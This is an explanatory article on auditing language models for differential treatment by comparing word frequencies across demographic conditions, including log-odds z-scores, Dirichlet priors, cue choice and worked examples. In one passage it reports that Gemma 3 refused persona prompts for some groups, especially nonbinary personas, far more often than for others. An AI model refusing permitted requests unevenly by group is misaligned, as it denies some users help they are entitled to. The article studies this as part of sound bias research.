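# Measuring differential treatment in generated text by comparing word frequencies across demographic conditions

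## What the method compares and where it comes from

Comparing word frequencies is one way to find out whether a language model writes differently for, or about, different groups of people. A researcher asks the model for the same kind of text many times, changing only the group named in the prompt, and then finds which words the model used more under one version of the prompt than another.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) compares the comments a model writes on the same eighth-grader's persuasive essay when the prompt states that the student is Black and when it states that the student is White. The study used 600 essays and four models. The words "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "should" appeared less often in comments for students described as Black. The comparison needs many essays because the models choose their words partly at random, so two comments on one essay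 differ even when the prompt stays the same.

A demographic condition is a set of prompts that name or imply one group, together with the texts the model produced for them. The attribute cue is the part of the prompt that signals the group. In the essay study, the cue is a short sentence about the student, but a name or a dialect can also signal the group. The study has a matched design because both conditions use the same 600 essays and differ only in the cue.

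### Treatment, portrayal and outcome

A language model shows differential treatment when it responds differently to otherwise identical requests because of the group that a cue in the request signals. Social scientists usually require more before they call something discrimination. Under the definition in the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report on research methods in the United States, a member of one racial group must be treated less favorably than a similarly situated member of another, and suffer for it. Word counts can show a difference in treatment, but showing that it disadvantages a group takes a separate argument, because some differences are harmless or even right. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave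 both sexes the same answer about it would be wrong.

The disadvantage can also be subtle. The National Research Council describes job interviewers who interrupt minority applicants more, ask them fewer questions or take a hectoring tone, which makes the applicants perform worse. Feedback that mentions evidence less often is a plausible written counterpart. But no student in the essay study received feedback or revised an essay, so the harm there is an inference.

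Stereotyped portrayal is distinct from differential treatment. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave models prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The answer may consist almost entirely of stereotypes, but it describes an invented person, and no user has received worse help than another. The two can overlap. Feedback that steers a Hispanic student toward family and culture both treats the student differently and relies on a stereotype.

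Unequal outcomes are also distinct from differential treatment. In 2002 the unemployment rate was 10.3 percent for Black Americans and 5.1 percent for white Americans, but the National Research Council does not infer from such gaps alone how much discrimination contributed. Researchers can also examine a language model's decisions without looking at its wording. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports an audit in which models returned short structured answers about patients. It detected none of the racial or sex disparities known from human pain assessment, but the opioid results were imprecise, and on six cases the audit could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Drug decisions are a form of treatment too, but word counts do not measure them. A model could also recommend the same dose to everyone and explain it more curtly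 to some, and the audit lists free-text answers as still to be tested.

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Once Upon a Bias*, a study of bedtime stories that models wrote for daughters and sons. They ask separately whether the stories vary with the child's gender, whether that variation matches gender stereotypes, and whether the stories narrow the roles and activities offered to a child. They write that their word measures cover the first two questions, but that showing a narrowing requires further evidence about how the words are used in the stories.

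### The statistics in plain words

Here, a token is one occurrence of a word in a text, not one of the word fragments that engineers also call tokens. The vocabulary is the set of distinct words. In an invented example, the comments in each condition total 100,000 tokens, and "evidence" appears 300 times in the Black condition and 400 times in the White condition. Its word rate is then 3 per 1,000 tokens in the Black condition and 4 per 1,000 in the White condition.

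The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the number of other tokens. They are 300 to 99,700 in the Black condition and 400 to 99,600 in the White condition. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, and the natural logarithm of that, the log-odds ratio, is about −0.29. Researchers take the logarithm because it makes the scale symmetrical around zero, which means no difference. Swapping the two conditions changes the log-odds ratio from −0.29 to +0.29, whereas the plain ratio would go from 0.75 to 1.33.

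If the researcher generated new comments from the same prompts, the word counts would differ slightly, and so would the log-odds ratio of −0.29. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation, which is about 0.076 for these counts. The z-score is the log-odds ratio divided by its standard error. Here it is about −3.8, so the difference is nearly four times as large as the typical variation. If "evidence" had occurred only 3 times in one condition and 4 times in the other, the odds ratio would still be 0.75, but the standard error would be about 0.76 and the z-score about −0.4, which is too close to zero to be good evidence of a difference.

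The customary cutoff is a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. When a word's true rate is the same in both conditions, its z-score will still pass the cutoff by chance about one time in twenty, provided that the standard error is right. Such a result is a false positive. Because the method tests every word in the vocabulary, a 5,000-word vocabulary with no real differences would still produce about 250 false positives, more than enough to support a convincing but false account of how the conditions differ.

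### Marked and unmarked groups

The best-known version of the method takes its name from an idea in linguistics. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) traces the terms "marked" and "unmarked" to Nicholas Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson in the 1930s. Trubetzkoy applied them to pairs of sounds. In German, *d* is marked by its voicing, which *t* lacks. Jakobson extended the idea to meaning. In Russian, the marked word *oslíca* can only refer to a female donkey, while the unmarked word *osël* is the default, used for a male donkey and for donkeys in general.

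Cheng and colleagues credit the linguist Linda Waugh with later extending markedness to gender and race, in 1982. Waugh observed that masculinity tends to be the default and that American texts usually mention a person's race only when the person is not white. Speakers tend to name marked groups explicitly and to treat unmarked groups as the default, leaving them unnamed. Cheng and colleagues tie this difference to power, since the unmarked groups are the dominant ones. Tan and colleagues extend the idea to schools, where low achievement, lack of motivation or a learning disability marks a student as departing from what the institution expects.

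"Markedness" has no single settled meaning. Haspelmath counts twelve senses of the word in linguistics, including overt coding, rarity in texts and difficulty of pronunciation, and recommends that linguists drop it and name the specific sense they mean. The social use seems to combine at least two senses, explicit naming and departure from a norm. A prompt can name a group explicitly without departing from the norm, as "The student is White" does by naming the group that speakers usually leave unnamed.

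### From Senate speeches to model outputs

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, had long compared word counts in much this way. They compare the texts they are studying with a reference collection and list as keywords the words whose frequencies differ significantly under a chi-square or similar test.

The score that bias researchers now use comes from political science. In *Fightin’ Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) wanted to know which words separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. They tried simple measures first. Differences in raw counts made "the", "of" and "and" Republican words, because raw counts favor whichever side talks more. Proportions corrected for that, but very common words still dominated both parties' lists. Deleting common function words promoted the irrelevant word "Senate" and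 discarded "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion. Odds ratios favored rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for some form of "baby".

Dividing each log-odds ratio by its standard error produced word lists that someone who had followed the debate would recognize. One side's words were about babies and the details of a procedure, and the other's were about women and their right to choose. A few function words were still too prominent, so Monroe and colleagues added an informative Dirichlet prior. The prior adds imaginary word counts in proportion to ordinary usage (in their case, Senate speech on all topics), which pulls weakly supported differences toward zero.

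They also explained why they did not train a classifier to guess a senator's party from the words. Party plausibly shapes word choice, not the reverse, and the party is already known. The same reasoning applies more securely to language models, because the experimenter sets the attribute cue before the model writes anything.

An intermediate step was to study text that people address to others. In *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues applied the score to about 71 million chat messages from viewers to 200 female and 200 male streamers on Twitch, a site where people broadcast themselves playing video games. In popular channels, words about the body and appearance distinguished messages sent to women, and game vocabulary distinguished those sent to men. The researchers matched the streamers on how busy their chats were, but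 they could not have a woman and a man broadcast the same session. Researchers studying a language model can avoid this problem by submitting the same input twice.

Cheng and colleagues brought the score to model outputs in 2023, in a study of generated self-descriptions, and called the procedure Marked Words. Later papers apply the same kind of score to other text. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) uses it on stories about caste and religion, and *InsideOut* (2025) uses a simplified variant on interview scripts for different cultures. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to shopping advice. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), the cue is a male or female voice rather than text, and the models write a profile of the speaker. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) uses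 the number of marked words as an outcome for comparing ways of wording a persona prompt.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) uses the method to compare language models rather than demographic groups, finding each model's characteristic two-word phrases in a collection of 145,090 texts. The score picks up any difference between two sets of texts, whatever its cause, so these phrases can reflect topic as well as style. Those for GLM-4-32B include "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures", which are plainly a matter of style, while those for gpt-oss-20b include "merkle root", a cryptography term that partly reflects what that model was writing about.

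### Why researchers wanted to do without a word list

The older approach counts how often a text uses words from a lexicon, a list of words that a researcher has already tied to a stereotype. Few people would think to include "evidence" or "should" in a lexicon of racial stereotypes, so this approach would usually miss differences in how often those words appear.

Cheng and colleagues tested the lexicon approach on their own generated descriptions, using published lists of traits that Americans stereotypically attach to Black and to white people. The descriptions used only words from the Black list that seemed positive, such as "tall" and "athletic"; "violent" and "lazy" never occurred. Descriptions of white people by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, even contained more words from the Black list than its descriptions of Black people did. Taken at face value, that count would suggest that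 the model stereotyped white people as Black. A description of a Black woman by the later GPT-4 emphasized melanin, coiled hair and strength handed down through generations, a pattern that counting a few listed traits misses.

Researchers still use word lists because they have advantages: the researcher decides beforehand what counts, runs a dozen tests instead of thousands, and gets a result that is fairly easy to interpret. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that words of agency (acting, achieving) were more frequent in stories for sons than in stories for daughters (34.9 per 1,000 tokens against 32.1), while words of communion (warmth, connection) were less frequent (46.0 against 49.3). However, their list of career words matched only 320 times in more than 62,000 stories, and three of the 16 models never used a word from it. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), which studies messages that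 models tailor to readers by gender and age, shows another limit of lists. It measures each category as a share of all the listed words, so a change in the rest of the vocabulary cannot affect the result.

Researchers who work without a word list still use judgment, but later, when they decide what the surviving words have in common. Tan and colleagues deleted words that belonged to the essay topics, such as "landform" and "alien", and then agreed on how to interpret each remaining word by looking at its use in the comments.

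### The steps in order

1. Choose the attribute and the cue that will signal it, and write a prompt that stays the same in every condition apart from the cue.
2. Generate many texts per condition, from the same inputs wherever the task has an input such as an essay.
3. Split the texts into tokens and count every word separately for each condition.
4. Choose the reference group, the condition against which to compare another condition's word use. It can be a named group, such as White students, or the baseline condition, which is the same prompt with no demographic attribute stated.
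5. Calculate each word's log-odds ratio with the prior included, and divide it by its standard error to get the z-score.
6. Keep the words beyond the threshold, and check that chance alone would not have produced a similar list. Tan and colleagues also required at least 30 occurrences of a word and a significant result in more than one model.
7. Return to the texts and read the words where they occur before deciding what the difference amounts to.

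## Setting up the demographic conditions and generating the texts

### Whose attribute varies

A researcher can attach the demographic attribute to the person a text describes, the person whose work the model judges, the audience the model writes for, or the user who asks for help. This choice affects what a difference in word frequencies means.

Descriptions of invented people are the easiest texts to collect because they need only a label and an instruction. They suit a study of stereotyped portrayal, but some difference in wording is almost inevitable because the group is the subject of the text. When the model judges a person's work, as in the essay study, the work stays the same across groups, so the person's group should not affect its quality. This design comes closest to the social scientists' question about similarly situated people. However, the student in that study also reads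 the comments, so the model may have judged the essay differently or merely adapted its language to the reader. Word counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking the model to report to another teacher would help.

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, the demographic attribute describes the audience. Three models wrote short messages promoting fossil fuels or clean energy to men or women in four age bands. The first set had 48 messages, too few to compare single words. The second set had 1,320 messages, and its prompts also gave a US region and a theme such as patriotism. In this set, all three models used more words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", relative to hedges, such as "might", in messages for men than in messages for women. On a scale from −1 (only hedges) to +1 (only certainty), GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women. Other signs of forcefulness were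 less consistent, and Mistral Large used more commands in messages for women than in messages for men.

The paper concludes that the added context amplifies the differences, but it measured persuasion only in the larger set, so it has no comparison for persuasion. A prompt for a targeted message can also lead the model to adapt its text, so the direction of a difference is more informative than its existence.

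In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) assigned demographic attributes to the user. They told two models the nationality, gender and experience level of the developer they were assisting, then asked them to solve 1,055 programming problems. The correct program does not depend on who asks, so a difference in quality would be hard to justify. The setup also resembles real use, because assistants with a memory feature may store such details about their users.

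There is much stronger evidence that personas change a model's manner than that they lower the quality of its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put a culturally specific greeting, such as "Olá" or "Namaste", in about 65 percent of its answers. Its programs passed all the tests 67.6 percent of the time in the baseline condition and an average of 66.0 percent of the time with a persona. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 18 personas, a junior nonbinary developer from India, differed significantly from the baseline. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher with a persona than without one.

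### Choosing the attribute cue

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The examples below show how they signaled a Black user.

| Attribute cue | Example | In its favor | What else it may convey or change |
|---|---|---|---|
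| Label | A memory note that the user is a Black male | Clear, and leaves the request unchanged | A wish for a personalized answer |
| Name | A memory note that the user is called Tyrone | Common in accounts and documents | Class, age, nationality |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | Present in real messages | Grammar, vocabulary, formality |
| Conversation history | An earlier exchange about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | Present in any continuing conversation | Topic, length, writing style |

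Labels are the clearest cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 identified users labeled as Black more than 99 percent of the time. When the cue was a name, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black in 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names. When the cue was a conversation history, every model guessed this in less than 2 percent of cases.

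Labels are also artificial, since few people state their race when they ask about overtime pay. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues on 24 combinations of a task and an attribute. A label in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 combinations, while a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) did so in one. They suggest that models treat a label as a signal to personalize the answer, even where the attribute is irrelevant. A study that uses only labels may therefore overstate the differences most users experience.

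Using names to signal demographic group has a longer history, which *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* traces to labor economics, where otherwise identical résumés drew more callbacks under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. Names are realistic, but they also carry information beyond the demographic group being tested. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what a set of names conveyed. The models agreed completely on race, but one associated 93 percent of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while Qwen, a Chinese model, associated none of them with it. The same pair of names could therefore produce a class effect in one model and not in another.

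Names can also suggest an unintended nationality. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, and a model described a history enthusiast from Paris. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing majority and minority names separately within each of 12 countries. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews such threats to validity, along with ethical concerns such as cultural insensitivity.

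Writing a prompt in a dialect changes the wording of the request itself. This is a particular problem for word counts, because a model that mirrors its user's vocabulary will produce different words without making any assumption about race. Naming the dialect is not equivalent to using it. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) cite research on German in which models stereotyped dialect speakers more strongly when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples. *It's How You Ask* (2026) separated the effects of style and name by writing prompts in styles associated with women and with men, and ending each style of prompt with both female and male names. The style changed the answers more than the name did.

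Different cues for the same group can also lead to opposite conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue shifted a model's answer from the baseline condition on each request. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 within the same group when the kind of cue differed. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial differences in opposite directions. The models answered with yes, no or a salary figure, so the study does not show that lists of distinguishing words would also reverse.

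More direct evidence shows that the choice of cue affects word counts. In all five models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, names produced fewer marked words than labels. Tan and colleagues likewise found weaker and noisier effects from names. Fewer marked words could mean that the model stereotyped less or that it often failed to connect the name with the group. Asking the model in a separate conversation which group the name suggests would help distinguish these explanations. It is probably best to use at least two kinds of cue and report a separate word list for each.

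### Matched inputs, free generation and cause

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a matched design, placing 200 names in 211 short biographies and comparing pairs that differed only in the name.

Let *r*ᵢ(*c*) be the expected rate of a word when the model responds to input *i* under cue *c*. A matched comparison of Black and White labels estimates the average of *r*ᵢ(Black) − *r*ᵢ(White) over one set of inputs. If the two conditions used different essays, the result would mix the effect of the cue with differences between the essays.

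Free generation, such as the self-descriptions that Cheng and colleagues collected, has no input to match across conditions. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, the demographic cue still caused any systematic difference in the texts. But it may have done so by changing the topic, which in turn changed the vocabulary. A free design can therefore show that a label changes what a model writes, but researchers must give the model the same piece of work in each condition to show that the label changes how it responds to that work.

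Conversation histories fall between these cases because the final question can be identical while the earlier conversations differ in subject. Tonneau and colleagues limited this difference in one of their two datasets by choosing conversations that began with the same message.

All these designs support causal claims about the cue, not about group membership, because a label, a name and a dialect are different pieces of text and none of them is a person's race. Tonneau and colleagues found that OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The model evidently responded to the form of the request without identifying a group, at least not in any way that it could report.

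The effect is also specific to the cues in the study. The 200 names in the biography study were the most distinctive for each group according to a text-embedding model, which represents text as lists of numbers. These names signal the group clearly, but they may produce larger differences than the names most members of the group have.

### Repeats, temperature and wording

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer each time, so repeating a prompt adds little. At 1.0, it samples from its full range of likely answers. Cheng, Weeber, Tan and their colleagues all used 1.0, while Gupta and colleagues used 0.2. A researcher who wants to know what a product's users receive should use that product's temperature, and take several samples if the answers vary much at that temperature.

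Gupta and colleagues generated one answer for each combination of problem and persona. They justified this with a pilot on 30 problems, in which three runs of each prompt produced similar demographic references and code. Weeber and colleagues instead generated three answers to every prompt.

Repeating calls does not make up for a lack of variety in the cues. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) attaches a founder's profile to a pitch for a language-learning start-up. It crosses 2 genders, 6 origins, 3 names for each combination of gender and origin, 2 levels of education and 3 university countries. Each of the resulting 216 profiles is repeated 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model. Each origin gets 900 calls but only six names, so if a model associates one of those names with a celebrity, that association can affect 150 calls. GPT-4o supplied the names, and nobody checked how people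 perceive them. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender, and three largely different lists of that size gave nearly identical results.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* used 10 names per group with 10 samples each, and 100 samples of the same prompt for each label. Both conditions therefore had 100 texts per group for each wording, so the number of texts doesn't distort the comparison.

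The wording around the cue should vary too. Cheng and colleagues used six prompts and took 15 samples from each, while Weeber and colleagues used five templates. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the developer's background and kept the one that produced the most demographic references. They rejected the other four, including a plain line of context before the task. That choice makes sense for testing whether a model can respond to such information at all, but it makes the 65 percent rate of greetings closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday behavior.

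### Refusals, missing texts and length

Some prompts produce no usable text. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Google's Gemma 3 refused or answered as an AI assistant in up to 100 percent of cases for certain combinations of prompt and group, especially nonbinary personas in an interview format. The researchers used another model to find these answers and checked its judgments against human judgments on 300 texts. They removed the failures before counting words so that phrases such as "I cannot fulfill" would not dominate the word list. But a model that refuses more often for one group is already treating that group differently, so researchers should report the refusal rate for each condition alongside the word list.

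Missing texts can also distort a comparison of quality. GPT-OSS-120B failed to finish 3,928 of its 20,045 answers in the code study, mostly on hard problems. The baseline condition lost 275 of 1,055 answers, while the persona conditions lost between 177 and 228 each. This gap is 4 to 9 percent of the problems, about as large as the gain in accuracy with personas. Counting missing answers as failures could produce such a gain by itself. Excluding them could also bias the comparison, because the baseline would keep fewer hard problems. In a matched design, the researcher can compare only the inputs that produced a text in every condition and report how many inputs remain.

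Differences in text length can also make word rates misleading. Suppose a 100-token comment mentions "evidence" once, a rate of 10 per 1,000 tokens. If the model adds 50 tokens of praise for another student and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 6.7 per 1,000. The word now looks underused, although both students received the same advice. Word rates adjust for the total amount of text, but a lower rate can mean either that the advice is missing or that the text around it is longer. Reporting the average length for each condition and the share of texts that contain the word at least once helps distinguish the two.

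Limiting the length does not fully solve this. Cheng and colleagues stopped GPT-4's descriptions after 150 tokens (words or word fragments). This makes lengths more similar, but it cuts off the endings of long texts, along with any words that tend to come late.

Extra text can also affect other measures. Gupta and colleagues used a formula that includes the number of lines to score how easy the programs were to maintain. They warn that text in the user's native language could inflate the line count and so change the score. The differences in maintainability are negligible according to the paper's abstract, but large for some personas according to its results section.

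### Words that echo the prompt

A model often repeats the demographic label in its prompt. If only one prompt contains "Hispanic", that word will probably top the list of distinguishing words, which shows little more than that the model used its prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* therefore replaced every repeated label, name and pronoun with the placeholder "[identity]" before counting words. Cheng and colleagues removed explicit references to gender, race and ethnicity when they trained a classifier to guess the group from the text, so that it could not rely on the label.

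Words that are merely related to the label are harder to handle. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Llama 3.3's ten most distinctive nouns for men included "man", "gentleman", "male", "guy", "dude", "brother" and "bro". "Male" repeats the prompt, but "dude" and "bro" also address men informally, and the same model's messages to women scored as significantly more formal. Deleting every word for a man would therefore remove evidence of that difference in tone.

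The same word can simply repeat the prompt in one condition and be evidence of differential treatment in another. In the feedback that Tan and colleagues collected, "English" and "language" distinguished the feedback for English language learners, but the label in that prompt contained both words. The same words also distinguished feedback for Hispanic students from feedback for White students. The label for Hispanic students said only that the student was Hispanic or Latino, so the extra attention to English came from the model. Tan and colleagues deleted the vocabulary of the essay topics but kept these two words. Excluding them from every condition because they appeared in one label would have removed the result for Hispanic students.

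The code study shows why it is useful to count echoes separately. References to the user's nationality appeared in 30.2 percent of Gemini's reasoning, the working text that precedes an answer, but in only 8.6 percent of its answers. Greetings rose from 19.2 percent in the reasoning to 65.4 percent in the answers. Masking the nationality label would not remove "Olá", because the prompts did not supply that word. A sensible rule is to mask only the exact words of the cue, report how often they occurred, and show the word list both with and without them. If the output quotes the user's material, as essay feedback does, those quotations should also be removed before counting, since the student wrote them.

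### A complete design

The comparison of feedback for Black and White students by Tan and colleagues combines most of these choices:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Act as a middle school English teacher and write inline feedback to help the student revise |
| Conditions | No attribute; "The student is Black / African American"; "The student is White" |
| Inputs | 600 essays: 300 on compulsory community service and 300 on a landform on Mars |
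| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Repeats | One response per essay, condition and model, at temperature 1.0 |
| Total | 3 conditions × 600 essays × 4 models = 7,200 responses |

Each model's word test compares 600 responses in the Black condition with 600 in the White condition. Within each condition, every response is to a different essay, so the result applies to many pieces of student writing. However, one response per essay does not show how much responses to the same prompt vary. Generating a second response to every essay in the baseline condition would add 2,400 texts and measure that variation directly.

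## Calculating the score for each word

The calculation for each word needs its count in each condition and the total number of tokens in each condition. Suppose a model writes feedback on the same essays under two conditions, A and B, and produces 10,000 tokens in each. The table compares three words from this invented example, without using a prior yet.

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Difference per 1,000 tokens | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
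|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 620 | 560 | 6.0 | 0.11 | 1.86 |
| "spelling" | 60 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 3.11 |
| "semicolon" | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.66 |

The top-ranked word is "the" by difference in word rates, "semicolon" by log-odds ratio, and "spelling" by z-score. Of the three, only "spelling" passes the z-score cutoff of 1.96.

### Why simpler measures favor very common or very rare words

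The rates of common words can differ widely between conditions by chance. If the true rate of "the" were the same in both conditions, the observed difference would still typically be about 3.3 per 1,000 tokens. For "semicolon", the typical chance difference is only about 0.26 per 1,000. Ranking words by the difference in their rates therefore puts common words at the top even when the conditions don't differ.

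The log-odds ratio has the opposite problem because it measures proportional change. One or two extra uses can double or triple the count of a rare word, but they hardly affect the count of "the". The standard error of the log-odds ratio is about 0.06 for "the" and 1.08 for "semicolon".

Monroe and colleagues encountered both problems in the Senate speeches. They counted word stems, so "babi" covers both "baby" and "babies". When they ranked stems by the difference in proportions, "to" ranked as the most Democratic and "the" as the most Republican.

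Log-odds ratios raised a further difficulty because the ratio is infinite when only one party uses a word. Keeping such words put "bankruptci" and "church" among the most Democratic words, and "infant", "Chines" and "40" among the most Republican. Discarding them produced lists headed by "treati" and "perfect". Adding a small amount to every count made the ratios finite, but obscure words still dominated the lists.

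Some of those obscure words are connected to the debate. The Democratic senator Charles Schumer had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. But few people would call bankruptcy the main thing that divided the parties on abortion.

Requiring a minimum count doesn't solve the problem if the ranking still uses ratios. Monroe and colleagues point to a list in *Freakonomics* of the girls' names that best signal highly educated parents, headed by "Lucienne". A name had to occur at least 10 times to qualify, and they suspect that the names on the list occurred barely more often than that. The minimum removes the rarest names, and the next rarest take their place. A minimum works better alongside a z-score, which already accounts for the amount of evidence for each word.

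### The log-odds ratio, its variance and the z-score

For a given word, let:

- *y*₁ and *y*₂ be its counts in conditions 1 and 2;
- *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the total tokens in each condition;
- α be the number of imaginary uses of the word that the prior adds to each condition;
- α₀ be the total size of the prior, which is the sum of α over the whole vocabulary.

The smoothed log-odds ratio, δ, is:

δ = ln[(*y*₁ + α) / (*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α)] − ln[(*y*₂ + α) / (*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)]

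The top of each fraction is the total number of real and imaginary uses of the word, and the bottom is the total for all other words. A positive δ means the word is more typical of condition 1. With no prior, α and α₀ are zero and δ is the ordinary log-odds ratio.

The approximate variance of δ is:

σ² ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)

The square root of this variance, σ, is the standard error, so the z-score is:

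*z* = δ/σ

The variance has this form because a count that arises by chance typically varies by about its square root. A count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10 percent, while a count of 4 varies by about 2, or 50 percent. Taking a logarithm turns this proportional variation into absolute variation, so the logarithm of a count *y* has a variance of about 1/*y*. The variances of the two conditions then add. This reasoning assumes that every token is an independent draw, which is not true of real texts.

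For "spelling" without a prior, the odds are 60/9,940 in condition A and 30/9,970 in condition B. Their ratio is 2.006, and its logarithm is 0.696. The variance is 1/60 + 1/30 = 0.05, which gives a standard error of 0.224 and a z-score of 3.11.

Monroe and colleagues also give a longer variance formula, which adds a term for all the other words in each condition:

σ² ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*n*₁ + α₀ − *y*₁ − α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α) + 1/(*n*₂ + α₀ − *y*₂ − α)

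The extra terms lower the z-score of "the" from 1.86 to 1.80 but leave the z-score of "spelling" unchanged to two decimal places. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a very common word with a score near the cutoff passes it.

A chi-square test of each word selects almost the same words as the z-score without an informative prior. The test compares the observed counts with those expected if the word had the same rate in both conditions. For "spelling", the chi-square value is 10.05, and its square root, 3.17, is close to the z-score of 3.11. Monroe and colleagues still prefer the z-score because a chi-square value is always positive, so it doesn't show which side used the word more. They also see no obvious way to interpret its size as a weight for the word.

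### How the prior changes the score

The informative Dirichlet prior adds the same imaginary text to both conditions. This makes their word frequencies more alike, which pulls the log-odds ratio toward zero.

The total size of the prior, α₀, determines how far the ratio moves. Pooling the two conditions is a simple way to obtain the imaginary counts. "Spelling" occurs 90 times in the 20,000 pooled tokens, so a prior of 2,000 tokens adds 9 uses to each condition. The next table shows what happens to "spelling" as the prior grows while the real counts stay at 60 and 30.

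| Size of the prior (tokens) | Imaginary uses of "spelling" | Log-odds ratio | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 0.70 | 0.224 | 3.11 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 2.86 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.151 | 2.24 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 0.22 | 0.122 | 1.83 |
| 100,000 | 450 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.96 |

When the prior uses the pooled counts at full size (20,000 tokens), the z-score for "spelling" falls below the cutoff even though condition A used the word twice as often. A larger prior also shrinks the standard error, because the formula counts imaginary uses as real evidence. But the log-odds ratio shrinks faster, so the z-score still falls.

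When the two conditions each have *n* tokens and the prior comes from pooling them, the prior divides the z-score by about √(1 + α₀/*n*). At full size α₀ is 2*n*, so the z-score is divided by about √3, or 1.73. Keeping the cutoff at 1.96 then has roughly the same effect as using no prior and raising the cutoff to 3.4.

A stricter cutoff is sensible when testing thousands of words. But a reader who sees "z > 1.96" will assume the usual standard of evidence, and the study may have applied a much stricter one without stating it.

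### Where the background counts come from

The rule of thumb also shows that pooling the two conditions makes the test stricter but does little to move function words down the list. The prior lowers the score of nearly every word by the same factor, so their order barely changes. With the prior at full size, "spelling" scores 1.83, "semicolon" 1.08 and "the" 1.07.

The Senate-wide background counts that Monroe and colleagues used avoid this limitation. Words such as "the" are about as common in Senate speech generally as in the speeches on abortion, so the prior adds many imaginary uses relative to the real ones. A word such as "infant" is much rarer outside the abortion debate, so its score shrinks less. With this prior, "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words.

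In the invented example, too, background text from outside the comparison makes the vocabulary of the task stand out more. Suppose the prior is worth 10,000 tokens and comes from general English, where "the" has the same rate as in the feedback but "spelling" occurs only once. The z-score of "the" is then 1.31, the same as with a pooled prior of that size, but the z-score of "spelling" rises from 2.24 to 3.08.

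Strictly speaking, a prior should not depend on the data under analysis. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does, because their background text includes the abortion speeches, but nearly all of that text comes from other topics. A prior pooled only from the two conditions uses the same data twice. This favors neither condition, but the prior then adds no outside information about ordinary usage.

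A prior built from outside text has its own drawback, since it can rank some infrequent words too high. Kessler's notebook *Classy words* compares scoring formulas on positive and negative film reviews, with 156 plot descriptions as the background text. As Kessler increased the size of the prior, the infrequent word "winning", which occurred only in positive reviews, rose above more frequent words that were also typical of positive reviews. This is probably because "winning" rarely or never appeared in the plot descriptions, so the growing prior hardly affected it.

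For model outputs, the same model's answers to many similar tasks with no stated demographic attribute may be a good source of background text. Those answers would reflect the model's ordinary vocabulary, including phrases it uses often, and the prior would not include the texts being compared.

### Conditions of different sizes

A prior can also make a word's rate appear to differ between conditions when it doesn't. Suppose condition A has 10,000 tokens, condition B has 100,000, and "spelling" occurs 6 times per 1,000 tokens in both, so the real counts are 60 and 600. The background text has 10,000 tokens and uses "spelling" only 10 times.

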